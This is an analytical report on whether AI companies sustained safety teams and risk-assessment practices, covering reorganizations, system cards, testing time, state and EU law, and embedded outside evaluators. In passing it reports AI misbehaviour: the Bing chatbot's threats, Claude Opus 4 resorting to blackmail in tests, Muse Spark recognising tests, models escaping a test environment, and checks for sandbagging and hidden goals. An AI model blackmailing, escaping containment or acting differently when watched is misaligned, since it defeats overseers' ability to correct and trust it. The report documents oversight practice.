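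The total of 350 can mislead, because about 220 of those people also had another job in 2023. The multitask model predicts that they will put the other job first when a launch is near, and Montgomery's account of the pressure from above makes that a reasonable fear in this case. Microsoft had spread its central security staff around the company in a similar way in 2014.

Even at full size, the team may not have changed many decisions. In 2022 its members warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists and take away their income. They suggested blocking the artists' names. Employees told *Platformer* that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, while Microsoft said it had altered the tool in response to the warning.

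Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, soon produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations, and the company limited users to five questions per conversation. Nobody has shown that the earlier cut was responsible. A team of 30 might have foreseen the problem, but Microsoft's engineers had very little experience with such a powerful model.

A separate body, the Deployment Safety Board, handled severe risks. Microsoft ran it jointly with OpenAI to review the most powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of the new Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The company bypassed the board while it was still in place, so the end of Ethics and Society cannot explain this lapse, the most serious one known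 from that period.

### Meta turns reviews into questionnaires

Meta has broken up its responsibility teams more than once. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen people who looked for possible harm in its products. Responsible AI had worked since 2019 on problems such as whether Meta's algorithms treated different groups of people fairly. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had dissolved that team too, moving most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure.

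When Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team, a spokesperson said that the former members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The basic argument for embedding these specialists in generative AI is that Meta was about to take the most risks there. But an earlier round of cuts had already left the team much smaller, and former employees told *Business Insider* that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act. The team may have lost much of its influence before Meta dissolved it.

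Meta made a larger change in 2025. It had long required human reviewers to assess the risks of new features before launch, partly because of a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. In May, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire, and software usually returns an immediate decision with a list of requirements, which the team then confirms it has met. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new or complicated ones, but the documents indicated that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

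Meta's plan is reasonable if it frees experts to spend their time on difficult cases, but its results also depend on how many problems the software catches in routine features. To use invented numbers, suppose Meta launches 1,000 features a year and 30 have a serious problem, 10 among the 100 that look complicated and 20 among the 900 that look routine. Overworked reviewers who check everything catch 60% of the problems, or 18. If they check only the complicated features, they have more time and catch 90% of the problems there, or 9. The software must then catch at least 9 of the 20 problems in the routine features, or 45%, for Meta to catch as many problems as before.

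The software probably can't do that, because it relies on the product team's own answers. It can spot a problem that the team has described without recognizing it as one, but it is unlikely to catch a problem the team never thought of. Zvika Krieger, who had led Responsible Innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. "It's not what they are primarily evaluated on," he said, which is the problem the multitask model describes. He also recalled that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises.

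In October 2025, Meta laid off staff in the organization that had carried out the reviews, more than 100 people according to the *New York Times*. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told employees that Meta had been replacing tailored manual reviews with a more consistent automated process, and that the results had become more accurate and reliable. He may be right about routine cases, but the layoffs weaken Meta's original argument that automation would give its experts more time for hard cases, because they left Meta with fewer experts.

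In February 2025 Meta published a framework for severe risks from its most capable models, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company's testing for these risks seems to have been limited at first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven companies had published about such tests, including Meta's tests of Llama 4, in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It concluded that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were reporting substantive work.

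By April 2026 Meta was publishing more. It released a new model, Muse Spark, with safety results under an updated framework that also covered loss of control. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. This is a problem for Meta because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta disclosed the finding and decided it was not a reason to delay the release.

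Meta's work on severe risks appears to have grown while the company cut its reviewers of product risk. A prediction about the quality of Meta's weapons tests based on the October layoffs would probably have been wrong. It is not publicly clear how many human reviewers of product risk remained in 2026, or whether any of them helped assess Muse Spark.

### Twitter and xAI

Twitter's machine-learning ethics group, led by Rumman Chowdhury, studied the company's own algorithms, and that work seems to have ended when Twitter cut the group. In 2021 the group found that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter stopped using it for most photos. The group also published evidence that the site's recommendations amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it studied. Elon Musk bought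 Twitter in October 2022 and laid off nearly all of the group a week later.

No other team publicly took up this research. Twitter had just cut about half of its workforce, so few people were left to continue it, and no law or published framework required anyone to do so. The group had not studied severe risks from frontier models, which Twitter did not build.

Musk's AI company, xAI, builds frontier models, but there is little evidence about its staffing. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people in senior safety roles had recently announced they were leaving, and that the safety team had already been small. At the time, users were getting xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and of children. The departures may have made that failure more likely, but the three gave no public reasons for leaving, and xAI's leaders had wanted a less restricted chatbot for years.

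xAI was testing for some severe risks before those departures. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August 2025, identifies biology as the area of highest concern because the model's abilities there significantly exceeded those of human experts. Outside testers judged that its skill at cyberattacks was still below that of a human professional. xAI did not test nuclear or radiological capabilities at all, on the grounds that international controls on the materials already kept the risk low. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported another round of tests for abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses.

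These cards show that somebody was doing the work in the summer of 2025 and that their authors were willing to publish a worrying result about biology, but not whether anyone with the same skill was doing the work after January. Small teams are especially vulnerable to departures. If three people leave a team of six, one of them may have been the only person who understood the biology tests.

### Anthropic keeps its teams and changes its promise

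In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened the rule that gave its risk assessments their greatest potential effect, though it did not dissolve a team.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its design and application. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, has held the post since 2024. Evidence comes from several teams, including one that tests models for dangerous capabilities, one that designs safeguards against misuse, and alignment researchers who look for signs that a model deceives people or pursues its own goals. Under the version in force from October 2024, the company presented the evidence in separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision. They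 had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors and is meant to protect the company's public mission.

This arrangement makes clear which individual is responsible for the policy, which OpenAI's current framework does not. It is less satisfactory on independence, because Kaplan also helps lead the research that produces the models. He therefore has to judge work in which he has a stake, much as Mia Glaese does at OpenAI.

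Kaplan and Amodei did use the policy to take a burdensome precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier model had, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also reported in the Claude 4 system card that it had looked for hidden goals and deliberate underperformance, and that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in some test scenarios.

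Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause rather than train models beyond a given level of capability without the safeguards for that level. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and places some of the strictest safeguards in the second group. It still says it would delay development in some circumstances, mainly if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

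The company added some obligations at the same time. It must publish a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. The old policy had no equivalent of these reports. Outsiders will review them in certain cases. METR examined part of one in October. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped the Preparedness team's monthly report from its rules in 2025.

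Kaplan defended the revision in an interview with *Time*, arguing that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, the world would not become safer and Anthropic could no longer do research on the most capable models. In 2023, the company had expected tests to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous, which made a rule that depended on a sharp line hard to apply.

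Critics can reply that Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because pausing would then put the company at a disadvantage. The new conditions also rely heavily on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, who must decide whether the company is ahead and whether a risk is significant.

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic finds in January 2026 that a model has crossed a threshold and that the safeguards are not ready. The policy requires a pause. In March, when a rival has an equally strong model, the same evaluator makes the same finding, with the same team and manager. Anthropic must now describe the risk in a report, and its leaders may decide to continue. An outsider who checked only the organization chart, staff numbers and test results would find no difference between the two months.

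## Which assessment practices continued, and which lapsed?

The leading AI companies have mostly kept testing their models and publishing the results, though Google and OpenAI both fell behind in the spring of 2025. They have been less reliable about work that isn't needed for a launch, such as studying dangers that nobody can yet measure. Whether a company keeps its safety teams can be a poor guide to whether their work continues. Anthropic kept its teams but weakened its promise to pause, so outsiders learn more by checking each practice separately.

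### System cards

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report with every major model that advanced the state of the art. They made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted this with Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta, which had published theirs at launch. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government had also tested it.

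The six-page report appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had suggested two explanations on social media. Google might not have finished its tests when it released the model, or it might have decided to withhold results until the model was available to all users. The second explanation fits Google's description of the release as a "preview", but members of the public were already using the model. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

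Google published a longer report in late June. Two months later, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers had signed a letter about the delay. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, answering a question it had avoided in April.

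OpenAI also had lapses that spring. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its card. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 and said there would be no card, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a card. Without a card for GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below.

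The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The day after that, it released two reasoning models, and its *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that neither had reached the High threshold in any tracked area. OpenAI was thus keeping its promise for frontier models, but it decided for itself which models counted as frontier.

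OpenAI has since published cards for much smaller launches, including a modest update in November 2025 (*GPT-5.1 system card addendum*) and a pair of voice models (*GPT-Live System Card*, 2026). Astra's card came out on the day of its release. Google has published long safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, Meta published safety results for Muse Spark, and Anthropic has added regular risk reports to its cards. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so they have fewer commitments that could lapse.

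### Capability evaluations and the time for them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept running capability evaluations on their main models, but how much time they allow for them is much harder to establish. The *Financial Times* reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess its models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had been given six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the change "reckless". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

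An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair. The company reasonably argued that it releases new versions more often because reasoning models can improve without a major new training run. It therefore relies on automated tests for each version, and experts occasionally check in depth that those tests still measure the right things.

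Whether short tests are enough depends on how much the model changes between long ones. Suppose a company used to spend 26 weeks testing one new model a year, and now spends one week on each of ten versions. A week may be plenty for a version that differs only slightly from the last. But after ten small changes, the model may be very different from the last one that experts studied for months, and no single week of testing would have revealed the whole difference.

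In April 2025, OpenAI also dropped its 2023 promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests give a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve, but version 2 of the framework does not require them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought it better to withdraw a promise than to keep it on paper and ignore it. He said on social media that OpenAI should have been clearer about the change, CyberScoop reported.

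None of the leading companies routinely publishes how many days its testers had. For Astra, outsiders can at least see that 25 days passed between the first public warning and the Critical designation. OpenAI has since proposed doing some of the work earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that companies should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for doing so.

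### Which dangers are on the list

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI divided autonomy into three parts and continued to track only self-improvement. It moved the other two parts to the Research Categories, along with nuclear and radiological weapons.

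Most of the criticism concerned persuasion. Under the old rules, a model was rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. It said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organization found it reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Chatbots have also talked people out of believing conspiracy theories.

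Persuasion is hard to test, which is a good reason not to set a threshold for it yet. It is a weaker reason to remove persuasion altogether, because OpenAI had just created the Research Categories for dangers that need more study before it can measure them.

Persuasion partly returned to OpenAI's risk assessment in May 2026. In its governance framework for Californian and European law, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four main risks. But it calls its approach "exploratory", sets no risk levels for manipulation, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Google's safety framework also covers manipulation. OpenAI's routine tests now also include delusions and emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which are serious harms to users but different from mass political manipulation.

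Google, Anthropic and Meta all revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI was still using its April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical that September. Soon after that version appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI published its standard for Critical cyber models about 16 months later, on the day it announced that it had such a model. The 2023 rules had made the Preparedness team responsible for forecasting how risks would change, and a forecast might have prompted OpenAI to write the standard sooner.

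### Dangers nobody can measure, and earlier promises

For each Research Category, OpenAI promised to develop threat models, work on better measurements and publish summaries "where feasible". It has done some of this, including testing whether Astra could deliberately underperform. But in 2026 it still described most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. Google's Argon report has at least 30 pages on loss of control, which suggests that a company can put considerable effort into a subject before it has reliable measurements.

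Google also seems to have kept a smaller promise, made in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (April 2025), to report regularly on dangerous capabilities. It later published such results for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organizations in its new safety approach and promised a revised Preparedness Framework. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company. The revised framework had not appeared by early December.

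Promises to pause have fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its rules, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than some critics suggested, but outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgment.

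### Did the lapses follow reorganizations?

| Lapse | Date | Most recent relevant change | Dedicated team at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's late Deep Research card | February 2025 | AGI Readiness closed four months earlier | Preparedness, with its own head |
| Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro card | March–April 2025 | Responsible AI teams joined DeepMind a year earlier | Yes, inside DeepMind |
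| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Reported 11 April 2025 | Head of Preparedness had just left the post, and its work was spread over several teams | Preparedness, without a head |
| No card for GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Same | Same |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | 15 April 2025 | Same | Same |
| Anthropic's weaker promise to pause | February 2026 | None known | Yes |

Three of OpenAI's lapses became public within five days, a few weeks after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness. Despite the timing, there are reasons to doubt that the reorganization caused them. Candela had helped write the framework that removed persuasion, and a company does not usually rewrite such a document in three weeks. OpenAI had also published the Deep Research card late while he was still in charge.

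Google also fell behind on its reporting in the same weeks, although it had not recently broken up a safety team, which suggests that the two companies shared a problem. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. Both companies were releasing models quickly, and neither faced much of a penalty for a late report.

There is therefore little evidence that losing a team caused these lapses. A team may still have prevented other lapses that outsiders never heard about, and a head of Preparedness with a secure position might have insisted on a card for GPT-4.1. Since July 2026, OpenAI has published Astra's card on time after a much larger reorganization, but by then it also had legal duties to publish.

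### What the safety and transparency indexes measure

Two independent indexes compare companies over time. For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gathers public documents and survey answers about nine companies and sorts this evidence under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the subjects they know best, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each of six domains, then averages the six domain grades.

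In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI an F. OpenAI had the best result for risk assessment, more than a year after it spread its preparedness work across several teams. The experts gave no company higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

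OpenAI received a C+ in the previous edition, announced in December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Its new score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below a C+. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, between the two editions, so OpenAI's one-grade drop may not reflect any change in its risk assessment.

xAI's grade fell from a D to an F, a larger drop but just as hard to interpret. Several senior safety staff had left by January, and the company did not answer the institute's survey. The lower grade could reflect worse safety work, less information about it, or both. The institute acknowledges this problem and says it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

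Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call it organized to prohibit developing superintelligence until it is safe. Still, expert graders can notice things a checklist would miss. In July, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The evidence in this edition ends on 3 June, so it cannot show the effect of OpenAI's July reorganizations.

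The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, measures disclosure more directly. It uses 100 indicators of whether a company has published a particular kind of information, such as how it built a model or how people use it. The best of ten companies scored 54 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so these averages are not strictly comparable.

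IBM scored 95 in 2025, although it does not build the most capable models and has less need to test for catastrophic risks. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* criticized both for publishing nothing about the risks of their models. But the index assessed xAI on Grok 3, and by the time the scores came out, xAI had published a model card for Grok 4 with worrying biology results. A low score can therefore be out of date. A company can also earn a high score by describing its training data and energy use, without showing that its weapons tests are any good.

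### What responsible-AI staff say

Interviews with staff give a closer view of the daily work than an index can. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later led the Twitter ethics group that Elon Musk cut. Interviewees commonly said that their organizations acted only under outside pressure, held nobody clearly accountable for the work, and rewarded other things. Some did the work on top of their official jobs, so it depended on their spare time and goodwill.

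Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about two dozen people in the technology industry. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had to persuade colleagues to adopt each new practice. Companies put launches ahead of ethics, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics used to set goals. Frequent reorganizations cut staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. A specialist might spend a year earning a product manager's trust and then have to start again with someone else. Raising concerns could also damage careers, especially those of people from marginalized groups.

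Staff sometimes got around these problems by attaching their work to something the company already required. In interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that people working on fairness often added their questions to existing checks, such as privacy reviews. This gave the work a deadline and an audience, but the practitioners worried that it distorted their goals.

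Persuading a company to give the work more priority is difficult too. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 practitioners what had succeeded. Their answers varied and sometimes conflicted, and the researchers found no universally reliable method.

These studies are small and mostly concern fairness and product ethics. People with complaints may also be more willing to give interviews. Frontier risk staff often have bigger budgets and the support of a published framework, so they probably depend less on goodwill. But the finding about reorganizations probably applies to them too, because evaluators also need colleagues who tell them about new models early and take their warnings seriously.

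### What keeps each practice going

| Practice | What mainly sustains it | Record since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Publication, a release gate and, more recently, law | Late or missing in spring 2025, regular at the leading companies since |
| Routine capability evaluations | Automation and a release gate | Continued |
| Long expert tests | A named owner who can ask for more time | Reportedly shortened at OpenAI, with no regular public figures |
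| Updates to threat models | A named owner, with some help from law | Irregular |
| Range of risks tracked | A named owner and law | Persuasion dropped by OpenAI, then partly restored |
| Research on dangers nobody can measure | A named owner | Some progress, but weak across the industry |
| Follow-up on promises | Publication and outside pressure | Mixed, with promises to pause doing worst |

Automation and release gates don't guarantee careful work, but they are more dependable than goodwill. That is why the fairness staff studied by Deng and colleagues attached their work to required reviews.

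A company could also make the search for new dangers a condition of release by requiring someone to describe a plausible harm that its existing tests would miss. A busy product team might submit the same paragraph at every launch, so the requirement would work better if the company gave the job to someone with time to investigate and let that person delay the release when the answer was unconvincing.

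## Can laws and outside evaluators replace a dedicated team?

No law in force in December 2026 requires an AI company to keep a dedicated risk team. California and the European Union require large developers to assess severe risks and report on them, and New York will do so from January 2027, but companies mostly decide who does the work. Since October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

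### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the framework must cover, among other things, the use of outside assessors, the risks from models that the company uses only internally, and the governance practices that ensure staff carry the framework out. A company must describe these practices, but it could comply by describing a committee with no full-time staff.

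The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the same office, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

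That last power is more useful when a company writes its framework precisely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. The attorney general is not known to have acted on the complaint. A company that fears such complaints can write a vaguer framework, as long as it still covers the topics on the state's list.

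New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble SB 53. From 1 January 2027, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee companies, which will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act has required companies since August 2025 to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most powerful general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

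In the eighth commitment of that chapter, companies agree to assign four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees systemic risk. Executives manage the systemic risk from the activities they run. At least one executive, who may not also be responsible for research or product development, supports and monitors their work. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks on the board's behalf that the system works. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

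A company could meet this commitment without a central team, but it could not leave risk entirely to the people who build the models. Mia Glaese currently runs both safety and research at OpenAI, which would conflict with the code if no other executive monitored risk. Giving that role to someone without research duties would avoid the conflict.

The code is also more specific about competence than the American laws are. Evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In early 2025, before the code existed, OpenAI reportedly allowed only a few days. Companies must also normally use qualified outside evaluators, unless they cannot find any or the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe.

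Neither California nor the Commission is known to have fined an AI company under these rules by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to impose such fines for only four months.

### What a company must report when it splits its team

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue splits its 30-person assessment team among three product groups in March 2027. The head of the team leaves and nobody replaces them. The company sells its models in California, New York and Europe, and has signed the code.

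| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it report the split? | Only if the split materially changes its published framework | Same | Yes, if the split changes who is responsible for risk |
| To whom, and when? | The public, within 30 days, with reasons | Same | The Commission's AI Office, within five working days of approving the new framework |
| Could a regulator object? | Not to the split itself, only to a broken framework, a missing report or a false statement | Same | Yes, if nobody suitable is responsible or the work lacks resources |
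| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue, here $600 million |

In California, whether a company must report ending a team depends largely on the meaning of "material modification", which the law does not define, as DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out. Ending a team that the framework named would plainly change the framework, but if the framework mentioned only "our team", as OpenAI's does, the company could report nothing. However, announcing that the work was continuing as before, when nobody was doing part of it, could be a materially false statement, which SB 53 prohibits.

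The penalties also differ in size. If cutting the team saved $15 million a year, one Californian penalty would be a fifteenth of that saving. The maximum European fine would be 40 times the saving, so a 1-in-40 chance of receiving it would offset a year's saving. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the Commission would first have to show that the company's assessments or resources had become inadequate.

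Most of the evidence for that would have to come from employees. SB 53 requires a channel for them to report dangers anonymously. According to the law firm Steptoe, whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, and once they have made an initial case, the company must prove that it acted for other reasons. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who now spends one day a week on biology tests probably qualifies, but a former assessor who moved to an unrelated product may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

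SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect a frank conversation with an outside evaluator, the kind of contact at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. This gap matters more as companies rely on outsiders to find problems their own staff missed.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring works. In September 2026, after the incident, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access"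 to OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI announced the first phase, with four organizations, on 16 November. Apollo and METR were already known for testing frontier models. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
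| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, should follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game rewards | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

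Transluce's assessors will see much that outsiders have not seen before. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will work in OpenAI's offices, read models' unedited reasoning, and study transcripts of earlier training runs and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

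Critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list, which would make it difficult for an engineer to mention a problem quietly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

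The arrangement gives OpenAI little financial influence over at least two of the assessors. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. That may be useful to OpenAI, but it provides less independent scrutiny.

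Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but it has no one outside OpenAI to appeal to. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company, only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board. Both are on the committee, and Kolter chairs it, so the committee is more independent than the foundation's board as a whole.

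The rules on what outside testers may publish have improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved whatever its outside testers published. Under the new terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, the kind involved in July's incident, although the board committee will receive its full findings.

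All four projects concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring. None tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or searches for dangers that OpenAI has not listed. Other outsiders have done some of the biology work, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose virology test OpenAI has used. But the November programme would not cover these tasks if OpenAI had no staff of its own to do them.

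### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic kept its risk staff, so its reports show what a company with dedicated assessors can still get wrong. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support the company's view that the risk from misalignment was low. It argues, for instance, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably limit most kinds of harm.

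Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, but had no other special access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

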